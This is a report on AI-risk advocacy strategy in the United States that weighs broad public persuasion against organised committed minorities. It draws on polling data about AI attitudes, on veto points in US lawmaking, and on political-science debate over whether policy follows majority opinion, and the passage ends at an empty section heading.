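# Undecided majorities, committed minorities and AI risk policy

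## What is the dispute, and who counts as persuadable or committed?

Campaigners who want governments to act on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether to focus on the large part of the public that has no firm view or to organise the few people who already care a great deal. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, where wide public agreement has so far produced little national law.

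In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of US adults said that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Another 9% preferred faster development even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported maintaining the rules. Yet at the start of December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states making their own rules in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

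The 80% figure shows broad support for AI rules, but not which bills in Congress people would support, because Gallup did not ask which rules they wanted. Someone who wants a licence for every large model and someone who wants better protection for passwords could both have agreed. The question also used the word "maintain", though the country has few such rules. In the same survey, 54% wanted the government to write the rules for AI companies, and 53% wanted the companies to write a shared set together.

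### The strategies

Advocates of broad persuasion think most of the public has yet to hear the case. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, makes this argument at length. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.) It says that AI researchers, officials and heavy users of social media have mostly made up their minds, while the general public's opinion is "mostly the null value". It argues that people who know little about a subject adopt new beliefs about it most easily, and that a failed first attempt to persuade them makes the second harder. The essay therefore recommends that advocates inform ordinary people first, through comedians, newspapers and popular podcasts, which will then give politicians a reason to campaign on the issue. On this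 view, a small protest held too early does harm because it may be the first thing a voter hears about the subject.

The campaign group ControlAI works partly along these lines. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) of a "massive awareness gap with the public", and the group sponsored an episode of the YouTube series SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. Persuaders disagree about the message. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about extinction may not work at all, and *The AI safety movement needs normies*, in the AI publication Transformer, points to people's existing worries, such as job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance.

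The public may no longer be so uninformed. In June 2026, 68% of US adults told Gallup that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% in 2025, though a person can know how to use a chatbot without having heard any argument about AI's dangers. Another difficulty is that people who are open to one side's arguments are also open to the other's. In *Persuasion with precision*, a report from the consultancy Teneo, Van Riel, Cass and Shepherd (2026) tested which arguments about AI shift attitudes in Britain and judged the country "still persuadable". Companies can use such findings as easily as campaigners can.

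PauseAI, an international group that wants a global halt to frontier AI development, starts from the opposite premise. According to its *Theory of Change*, most people already want AI to slow down, and one of the things missing is urgency. Da Rui and Fournes illustrate the point in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. She hears an excellent briefing on AI risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because her voters never mention the subject. They then imagine the same meeting after six months in which many constituents have shown that they care enough to remember the issue at an election. The briefing is no better, but she now has the political support to act on it.

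The story has a real counterpart. Da Rui and Fournes report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. This is thin evidence, since it concerns one legislator and comes from a post that also asks for funding, but it gives a testable mechanism.

The two camps overlap. PauseAI also makes videos and gives talks, and the persuaders hope that informed voters will eventually apply pressure. They disagree about where additional money should go, and the answer may depend on how much time remains before transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The policy writer Anton Leicht, arguing against a mass movement for AI safety in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, says that politicians treat a small movement as a sign of a much larger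 public mood rather than chasing the 5,000 votes it commands. If he is right, a minority's power depends partly on what the majority seems to think.

A third group would rather the public paid little attention. This was long the normal approach. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince elite institutions. *The invisible side of AI governance*, by a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), describes the daily work. An adviser finds out what an official is working on this month, helps with that, and raises larger dangers once the two trust each other. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private in this way, such as writing a memo for a single policymaker.

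The argument for keeping quiet is partly about the quality of law. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once an aspect of AI becomes prominent, policy starts to follow the public's mood about the economy or big business, and anything that needs careful drafting suffers. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* also warns that opposition to AI safety could become part of one party's ideology. It draws on the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who described policy areas in which a few agencies, committees and interest groups settle matters in technical terms, through small adjustments.

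Insiders have achieved results, though some did not last. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits their approach with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and with testing and transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU began weakening and delaying its act. CeSIA's co-founder concedes that an election can end access to a minister's office, and that the public helps decide what officials may work on, with child safety the usual example. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay, shares the persuaders' view that low awareness causes inaction, but like the insiders it focuses on policymakers, giving priority to the 100 to 1,000 most influential.

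### Persuadable, committed, salience, intensity

People are persuadable on an issue if they have no view of it, or a view so weak that information, framing or a trusted source can change it or the priority they give it. An example is a resident who has never wondered whether the town should add fluoride to its water and will go along with whatever the family dentist says. Many people who told Gallup that they want AI rules are also persuadable, because they give the issue so little priority that they would never write a letter about it. Together with people who have no opinion, they make up the undecided majority.

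A committed person will vote, give money, protest or campaign on one issue and is hard to move from a position. The neighbour who has come to every council meeting for three years about a closed footpath is committed, and no leaflet from the council will send her home. A committed minority can stand on any side. Transformer reports that investors and technology executives backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. (Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.)

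Salience is how prominent an issue is in public attention compared with other issues. Tap water has almost no salience until the city tells everyone to boil it. Intensity is how much a person cares about an issue, shown by what they will give up for it. Two parents may both want a guard at the school crossing, but the one who takes unpaid mornings off work to stand in the road cares more intensely than the one who only ticks a box on a form. Intensity can be high even when an issue has no salience, as when someone cares deeply about a local footpath for three years while the public pays it no attention.

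An undecided person may be unsure whether AI is dangerous, what the government should do about it, or whether the subject should affect their vote. Someone can be unsure about one of these questions and have a firm view on another. In May 2025 Gallup surveyed 3,007 US adults and found most neutral on whether AI does more harm than good, but the 80% figure suggests that people without a firm view of the danger can still want rules.

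On remedies, the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found majorities in both parties for five proposals then before Congress. Respondents found some merit in the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but favoured the proposals anyway. This is good evidence of what people prefer once someone sets out the choice, but it doesn't show whether they had thought about it before or would again.

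Public concern about AI may not reach politicians. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls a first meeting with a politician's aide, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The co-founder found this hard to believe, since surveys showed that about four fifths of people were worried, but later concluded that people can be worried without contacting their politicians. Americans may since have begun to act on their concern. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But voters could have given that answer because they were angry about electricity bills or because they feared extinction.

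### Blocking, passing and shaping

When people say a group "influenced" AI policy, they can mean very different things. The group may have blocked a proposal, helped to pass a law, or shaped the details of one.

The clearest case of blocking came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Its opponents had little in common, but Leicht observes that a shared dislike of the measure was enough. He concludes that high salience works well for blocking measures and much less well for writing precise law. Connecticut did, however, pass a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. Governor Ned Lamont signed it although the Computer & Communications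 Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

Shaping is harder to see from outside. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its original text would bar states from imposing new obligations on those developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revision that would preserve more protective state laws. For a state with a strict law, the two versions are nearly opposites. A voter who told Gallup "yes" to AI rules could be content with either, so the poll doesn't help a legislator choose between them.

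### Why blocking is easier in the United States

A veto point is a stage at which somebody can stop a proposal, such as a committee vote, a floor vote or a president's decision whether to sign. A federal bill normally must pass a committee and a floor vote in the House of Representatives, and then the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. The president may then veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

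Suppose that a bill faces five such stages and has a 70% chance of passing each one. If the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17%. Real stages are not independent, since a bill that is popular in one chamber tends to be popular in the other, but opponents can still stop it by winning at any one stage.

Even a large election victory does not remove the problem. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. The party would still be four senators short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Crowell & Moring therefore call the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain while one party holds Congress and the other holds the White House.

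State bills can also be blocked at a single stage, and outsiders with no vote can put pressure on the people who control it. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed that developers of the largest models publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved his bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

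Veto points favour people who want to keep the current law. In July 2025 they helped defenders of state AI laws, who only had to stop Congress from overriding those laws. They work against anyone who wants a new federal safety law.

In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the prime minister comes from the legislature, and a government with a secure majority can usually pass the laws it wants. Campaigners therefore concentrate on getting the government to adopt their policy, often through pressure from its own members of parliament.

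## How many people are undecided about AI, and how firm are the opinions of the rest?

When pollsters ask whether AI's effects are mainly good or mainly bad, roughly four in ten Americans answer "both" or "not sure" if given those options. Far fewer are unsure whether the technology is moving too fast. How many people are undecided therefore depends on the question, and partly on which answers the pollster offers.

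In February, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults what impact they expected AI to have on society over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Some 31% expected equal amounts of good and harm, and another 13% were not sure. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center got nearly the same result when it asked a similar question in the summer (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the main results of the most recent large poll on the speed of AI development, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The table shows these results alongside those for a question that Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021. All the respondents were US adults, and words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

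| Poll, dates and sample | Question | Critical answer | Middle answer | Favourable answer | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times, 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow | about 1% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly | 19% right pace | 2% too slowly | 16% |
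| Pew Research Center, same survey | Will AI's impact on society over the next 20 years be positive or negative? | 40% negative | 31% equally both | 16% positive | 13% |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel…" | 52% more concerned | 37% equally both | 9% more excited | 1% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 16 June–19 July, 1,320 adults | Over the next 10 years, "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S. will be…?" | 39% negative | 35% equal | 18% positive | 8% |
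| Annenberg Public Policy Center, same survey | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little | 22% about right | 8% too much | 1% |

The last column varies partly because the questionnaires differ. Pew's June question had no "not sure" option, so the 1% are people who skipped it or, on the telephone, would not or could not answer. Its February questions had that option, and 13% to 16% of people chose it.

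Overall opinion of AI has barely changed in three years. The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, during ChatGPT's first months, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. But views of how AI will affect people's own lives are still becoming firmer and more negative. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% in April 2025, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

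### Why an answer can be shallow

Poll totals can stay steady while many individuals change their answers. The political scientist Philip Converse showed this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), using a survey in which the same Americans were asked the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people changed sides between interviews. If their views had been changing gradually, their answers should have matched less well over four years than over two. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, they matched about equally well over both periods. Converse concluded that a minority held fixed opinions on the question and that the others answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

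A similar check is possible for AI because 1,241 people answered the Annenberg survey in both spring and summer 2026. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means the two match perfectly. If, as Converse assumed, a share *p* of respondents have fixed opinions and everyone else picks at random each time from the same spread of answers, the expected correlation is *p*. On that assumption, about 64% of those who gave an opinion both times had a real one, and 36% were guessing.

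The true share of guessers is probably lower. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions make people look less consistent than they are, since someone with a settled view may hesitate between "somewhat negative" and "very negative". The Annenberg figures support him. People should know roughly how often they used AI in the past month, but the correlation for that question was only 0.66. Some had changed their habits, and others presumably found the answer categories hard to apply. Opinions about AI's impact are fairly stable compared with those answers.

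But people with a stable opinion may still change it when they hear an argument against it. Opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose from 49% to 61% between the same two interviews.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how people can have real feelings about a subject and still give changeable answers. Zaller argues that most people have a mixture of considerations, some of which conflict, and rarely work out what they add up to. When asked for an opinion, they answer from whichever considerations come to mind, which can depend on a news story or the previous question on the form.

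Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who spoke to the AP, fits the description. She regularly uses AI to create assignments, but she is deeply concerned about what it does to children. She might truthfully give a pollster a more favorable answer about AI after a question about lesson planning than after one about teenagers and chatbots.

### How wording moves the results

Removing the middle option has the clearest effect on poll results. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, so almost everyone chose a side, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The critical share is 18 points higher than in the Annenberg result, and the favourable share is 24 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the questions and months differ, but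 it suggests that people in the middle split fairly evenly when they have to choose, which gives campaigners little reason to count them as quiet supporters.

In late February and early March, NBC News asked the same 1,000 registered voters two questions about AI. When asked to weigh its risks against its benefits, 57% said the risks were greater and 34% said the benefits were, leaving 9% who gave neither answer. When asked how they felt about AI, 46% were negative and 26% favourable, leaving 28% who were neither (The Washington Times, 2026). Differences between samples can't explain the gap, because the same people answered both questions. Some voters evidently picked a side on the first question without having strong feelings about AI.

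Poll answers conflict most sharply on competition with China. In December 2025 Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that manages risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. Yet in September 2026 most respondents to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China does. Both majorities can be sincere, because Fox respondents had to choose between caution and staying ahead, while CBS respondents could favor both.

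Support for a pause is just as sensitive to wording. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until safety is proven. In the CBS survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and the common preference was to slow it down. The phrase "until safety is proven" gives respondents a reason for the pause and a condition for ending it, so the two results don't really conflict, though a legislator could still quote either one.

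Other questions combine two subjects. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who cares about jobs but has never thought about AI rules would say yes.

Two findings are more robust. The first is that people think AI is moving too fast. In the table, Pew's "not sure" option reduced the shares answering "about right" and "too slow" but barely changed the share answering "too fast", and 71% answered "too fast" in a May poll that YouGov (2026) describes. The second is that people want AI to be regulated more. In a different survey by YouGov (2026) this spring, 48% wanted AI much more regulated and 27% somewhat more. This seems to reflect more than a general wish to regulate industry, because AI was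 the industry Americans were most eager to regulate in a poll covering 40 industries, according to a memo by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026).

People agree less on who should regulate AI. In the Fox survey, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure. Congress faces a similar question over preemption.

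### Concern and priority

Few people mention AI when asked to name the country's problems in their own words. Gallup (2026) asks each month, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" From January to July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of adults gave an answer about the advancement of computers or technology, except in April, when 1% did. Gallup has no separate category for AI and may have counted some people who fear losing work to AI under unemployment, but that category never exceeded 3%.

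Prompted questions produce very different results. In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% thought it very urgent. But respondents could call regulation urgent without having to say what should wait.

Lists of issues come closer to measuring priority. Early in the year Blue Rose Research (2026), David Shor's polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. The firm's later polling placed AI above guns, climate change and abortion as an election issue, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

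By October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, within two points of guns and abortion, while the economy ranked first with 84%. Voters could call as many issues very important as they liked, and Pew's percentages add up to an average of about eight per voter. The question is therefore a weak test of whether someone is an issue voter, meaning a person whose vote depends on a candidate's position on one issue. The midterm exit poll on AI and data centres has the same weakness.

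Just before the election, Reuters and Ipsos asked people to name their top issue. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves at most 13% for all other issues, including AI.

AI became more important to voters during 2026, but mainly as one concern among many. Gallup's figures stop in July, before technology leaders issued their warnings that autumn, so the figures cannot show whether the warnings made more people think of AI unprompted.

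### Which dangers people name

When people described the future in their own words in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future*, job loss and economic displacement were by a wide margin the main theme. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked a slightly different question, why AI is unsafe, and respondents cited inaccurate information, misuse by bad actors and a lack of control and regulation.

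Even when people worry about jobs, they worry more about the country than about themselves. Pew found in June that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 29% of respondents were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI, which is about four in ten of those who were working. The gap matters for how strongly people feel, since they usually give up more to protect their own living than to improve conditions across the country.

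In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. Majorities saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), causing people to lose the ability to make decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%).

Loss of control ranks much higher when the question leaves out extinction. About 81% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most people in the CBS survey worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

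The Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, is reported to have found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. This is unconfirmed, and the figures would show a trend only if both surveys asked similar samples in the same countries the same question. US polls taken within a few weeks of each other in autumn 2026 found 81% and 33% for related ideas, so different wording alone could explain a drop that large. The 2026 polls show no sign of a collapse in concern.

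The Seismic Foundation's survey, published in July 2025, found people split roughly into thirds on whether AI made them hopeful about the future. Seismic also identified five audience groups that it considers ready for civic action. These groups may help a campaign choose its messages, but they can't be used to count the undecided because Seismic selected them for their readiness to act.

### Party, age, sex and use

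In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to the blog post *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to AP-NORC results reported in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*. The two polls asked different questions, and the YouGov poll at the end of May had found a gap of only five points on speed, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans critical of the pace.

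A partisan gap that opened in 2026 would fit Zaller's theory, in which people who follow politics accept arguments from leaders they trust and resist those from the other side. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down. Party loyalty can affect answers about AI, as Pew's February survey shows. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In 2026, with a Republican president, the figures were 61% and 74%. Still, 58% of Republicans in the Annenberg survey said the government had done too little.

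Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on the issue, 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, and most of the rest trusted both equally. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party on AI. In NBC's spring survey, 33% chose neither party and 24% saw no difference between them, according to Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* (2026). The Republican pollster Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs".

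Young adults use AI more than older adults do, but think worse of it. In an ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. This age gap seems fairly new. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes an earlier poll in which voters aged 65 and over were more likely than younger voters to say that AI was moving too fast. By December 2025, worry among voters under 30 had risen 13 points in two years, nearly twice the rise among all voters. Women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls.

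Opinions about AI's effects differ more by personal use than by party. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, against 29% of heavy users. Democrats and Republicans differed by five points. People who distrust AI may simply avoid it, so the figures don't show that using it improves anyone's opinion of it. Among non-users, 15% were unsure, against 5% of heavy users.

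### How large is each persuadable group?

The estimates below are for US adults. The groups overlap, so the shares cannot be added together.

| What people are undecided about | Estimated share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will do more good or harm | 43–44% | Middle and "not sure" answers in the Pew and Annenberg surveys |
| Whether AI is moving too fast | up to 16% | "Not sure" answers in Pew's February survey |
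| Whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation | 33% | "Not sure" answers in Annenberg's spring survey |
| Which party to trust on AI | about 56% | Adults who preferred neither party in the AP-NORC poll |
| Whether AI should affect their vote, though they want more regulation | 24–67% | Annenberg's 68%, less those who treat AI as a priority |

The range in the last row is wide because it depends on what counts as a priority. If everyone who called AI very important to their vote in Pew's October poll also wants more regulation, 24% of the public wants more regulation but gives it a lower priority. If only people who name technology unprompted count as making AI a priority, the figure is about 67%. Since the average voter called half of Pew's issues very important, the true figure is probably nearer the top of the range. This is likely to be the largest persuadable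 group for advocates of regulation, and its members lack a reason to put AI ahead of other issues.

Committed people are harder to count than undecided ones, because polls don't measure whether people act on their opinions. In the ABC poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. These figures are a rough upper limit on how many people feel strongly enough to act. Gallup's open question gives a much lower figure, but even 0.5% of US adults would be about 1.3 million people.

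## Do governments follow majority opinion?

Governments usually move in the same direction as public opinion, but majorities often fail to get the particular law they want. This matters for AI because most Americans say the government has done too little to regulate it, but far fewer have a view on any one bill.

### Changes in opinion and changes in policy

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro compared US opinion polls with government policy from 1935 to 1979. Among questions that pollsters had asked more than once, they found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, and checked how policy had changed by about a year later. Policy moved the same way as opinion in 43% of the cases and the opposite way in 22%, and in most of the rest it did not change. So when policy changed, it moved with opinion about two-thirds of the time. It did so more often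 when the shift in opinion was large and lasting, and when the issue was salient.

Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affects policy more than policy affects opinion, though they warned against assuming that government responds to the public everywhere. They studied shifts in opinion, so a rise in support from 30% to 45% would count even though it falls short of a majority. Overall concern about AI has hardly moved since 2023, while opposition to nearby data centres rose sharply in 2026. If policy still tends to follow shifts in opinion, policy on data centres should change sooner than policy on AI models.

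Policy changes opinion too, and the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out a "thermostatic" model of how this happens in 1995. Few people could say how many billions the government should spend on defence, but most can say whether it should spend more or less than it does now. Their answer depends on the gap between the policy they want and the policy they have:

demand for more = preferred level − actual level

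If the government supplies more, the gap between what people want and what they get narrows. Demand for further increases then falls, even though people's ideal level hasn't changed, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. In 1980 more than half of Americans said the country spent too little on defence. By 1985, after President Reagan's military build-up, fewer than one in five did.

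Polls that ask whether the government has done too little or too much about AI measure this gap. Suppose a voter wants rules of strictness 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, and current law stands at 1. A bill that raises the level to 4 cuts the gap from 5 to 2, and the voter may lose interest in a second, stricter bill. If the model is right, the share who say "too little", which was 68% in summer 2026, will shrink once Congress passes a law and grow if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them. But Wlezien tested his model on spending, which news reports can put into simple figures. Voters may find it much harder to tell how strict an AI law is, so a weak law could satisfy them as well as a strong one.

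### What Gilens and Page found

People who doubt that public opinion matters usually cite *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. (Page also co-wrote the 1983 study.) The paper also comes up in arguments about AI risk. *Our current big stupid*, a LessWrong post, asks what governments could do if 40% of people came to fear losing control of AI, and a commenter recommends Gilens and Page as a guide to what that 40% could achieve.

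Gilens and his research team collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in US policy. For each of 1,779 questions, they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution, whom they called average citizens, and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they called economic elites. They also identified which major interest groups supported and opposed each change. They found that the government made the change within four years in 588 cases, or 33%.

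*Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) reprints the main results. A higher number means the chance of a policy change rises more steeply with a group's support.

| Group | Coefficient when the model includes only this group | Coefficient when the model includes all three |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

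Each coefficient in the last column shows how the chance of policy change rises with one group's support when the positions of the other two are held constant. The coefficients are not shares of influence, so 0.76 does not mean that elites decide 76% of policy. The table shows that average citizens' support predicts policy fairly well on its own, but adds almost nothing to the prediction once the positions of elites and interest groups are known.

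Average citizens and elites usually agree, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Only the issues on which they disagree can show whose views governments follow, and because such issues are rare, a few unusual cases could skew the result. In Gilens's data, the two groups' levels of support had a correlation of 0.94. Elites' support therefore accounts for about 88% of the variation in average citizens' support (0.94 squared), which leaves about 12% for separating their influence.

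Part of this agreement comes from the surveys themselves, since an oddly worded question can push both groups' answers the same way. Gilens and Page corrected for this, which lowered the correlation to 0.78 and left about 39% of the variation not shared by the two groups. Their result therefore depends on the correction being right.

Even taken at face value, the result is compatible with average citizens often getting the policies they want. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, accepts that they do, because better-off people want the same policies. He worries that average citizens benefit without having caused the outcome, so they could not count on getting their way if the two groups disagreed.

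All three groups together account for only about 7% of the variation in outcomes (R<sup>2</sup> = 0.074). Another comment on *Our current big stupid* quotes a conversation in which the mathematician Spencer Greenberg concludes that Gilens and Page failed to explain why policies pass.

That claim is too strong, because R<sup>2</sup> is often low when the outcome is yes or no. Suppose half of all proposals have a powerful group's backing and pass 46% of the time, while the other half lack it and pass 20% of the time. The backing more than doubles a proposal's chances, yet R<sup>2</sup> would be only about 0.08.

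Still, a figure this low is hard to reconcile with the popular reading that elites dictate policy. Bashir found that change happened 23% of the time even when neither average citizens nor elites favoured it. He also swapped the two groups' coefficients, giving average citizens 0.76 and elites 0.03, and the model correctly predicted almost as many policy changes as before.

### The replies

Bashir argued that the method could have produced a near-zero coefficient for average citizens by accident, but his simulation is weak evidence for this. He simulated a world in which their true coefficient was about 0.4, and the method put it near zero in more than 20% of trials. However, he kept only the roughly 5% of simulated datasets in which each group's support predicted policy about as well as it did in the real data, and this filter helped pull the average estimate for citizens down to 0.11. Gilens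 reran the code without the filter, and without another step that shrank the coefficients, and got a near-zero result in fewer than 1% of trials.

A simple count is a bigger problem for Gilens and Page. Average citizens and elites agreed in about nine cases in ten. In the 185 of 1,779 cases where they disagreed, average citizens got the outcome they wanted 47% of the time. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien made the same point in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). Branham had already presented the critique at a conference of opinion researchers, as Reason reported in *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*.

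The count does not prove equal influence either. When the groups disagreed, average citizens were more often the ones who wanted no change. Because most proposals fail, average citizens could have expected to win more than half of these disputes without any influence, and the 47% they won is slightly less than that.

The political scientist Peter Enns has disputed Gilens's work for more than a decade. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns (2015) looked at issues on which middle-income and affluent people gave different levels of support. Policy still ended up about where it would have if lawmakers had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. This can happen because majorities of both groups can want the same outcome even when their levels of support differ, as when 80% of the affluent and 65% of the middle class back a proposal.

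Gilens replied that affluent people were twice as likely as the middle class to see the policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle class had fared as well as the affluent in those cases, about 20 outcomes would have changed over more than two decades.

*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) makes a more technical objection. Because rich and poor often agree, Gilens had limited some analyses to policies on which they differed by more than 10 percentage points. Across these 723 policies, he found a coefficient of 0.46 for people at the 90th income percentile and 0.02 for people at the 10th.

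Enns split the 723 policies into those that the affluent liked more and those that the poor liked more. Within each set, policies with more support from the poor were more likely to become law. This relationship disappeared when he combined the sets, because the policies that the poor liked more had higher support among the poor but were less likely, on average, to become law. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. When Enns took account of which group liked a policy more, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

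But the same upward slopes would appear if lawmakers listened only to the affluent. Among policies that have 20 points more support from the affluent than from the poor, when support among the poor rises from 30% to 50%, support among the affluent rises from 50% to 70%. Lawmakers who follow the affluent will adopt more of these policies, so the poor will seem to have influence when they have none. Enns himself says that Gilens's data cannot show whether one income group has more influence than another.

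He also found that, at any given level of support, policies the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to pass. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), a blog exchange with Enns, the statistician Andrew Gelman says this sounds close to what most people had already taken from Gilens. Enns replies that lawmakers have no detailed data on the gap between rich and poor opinion and would have little reason to follow it, so something else must explain the pattern.

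### What survives

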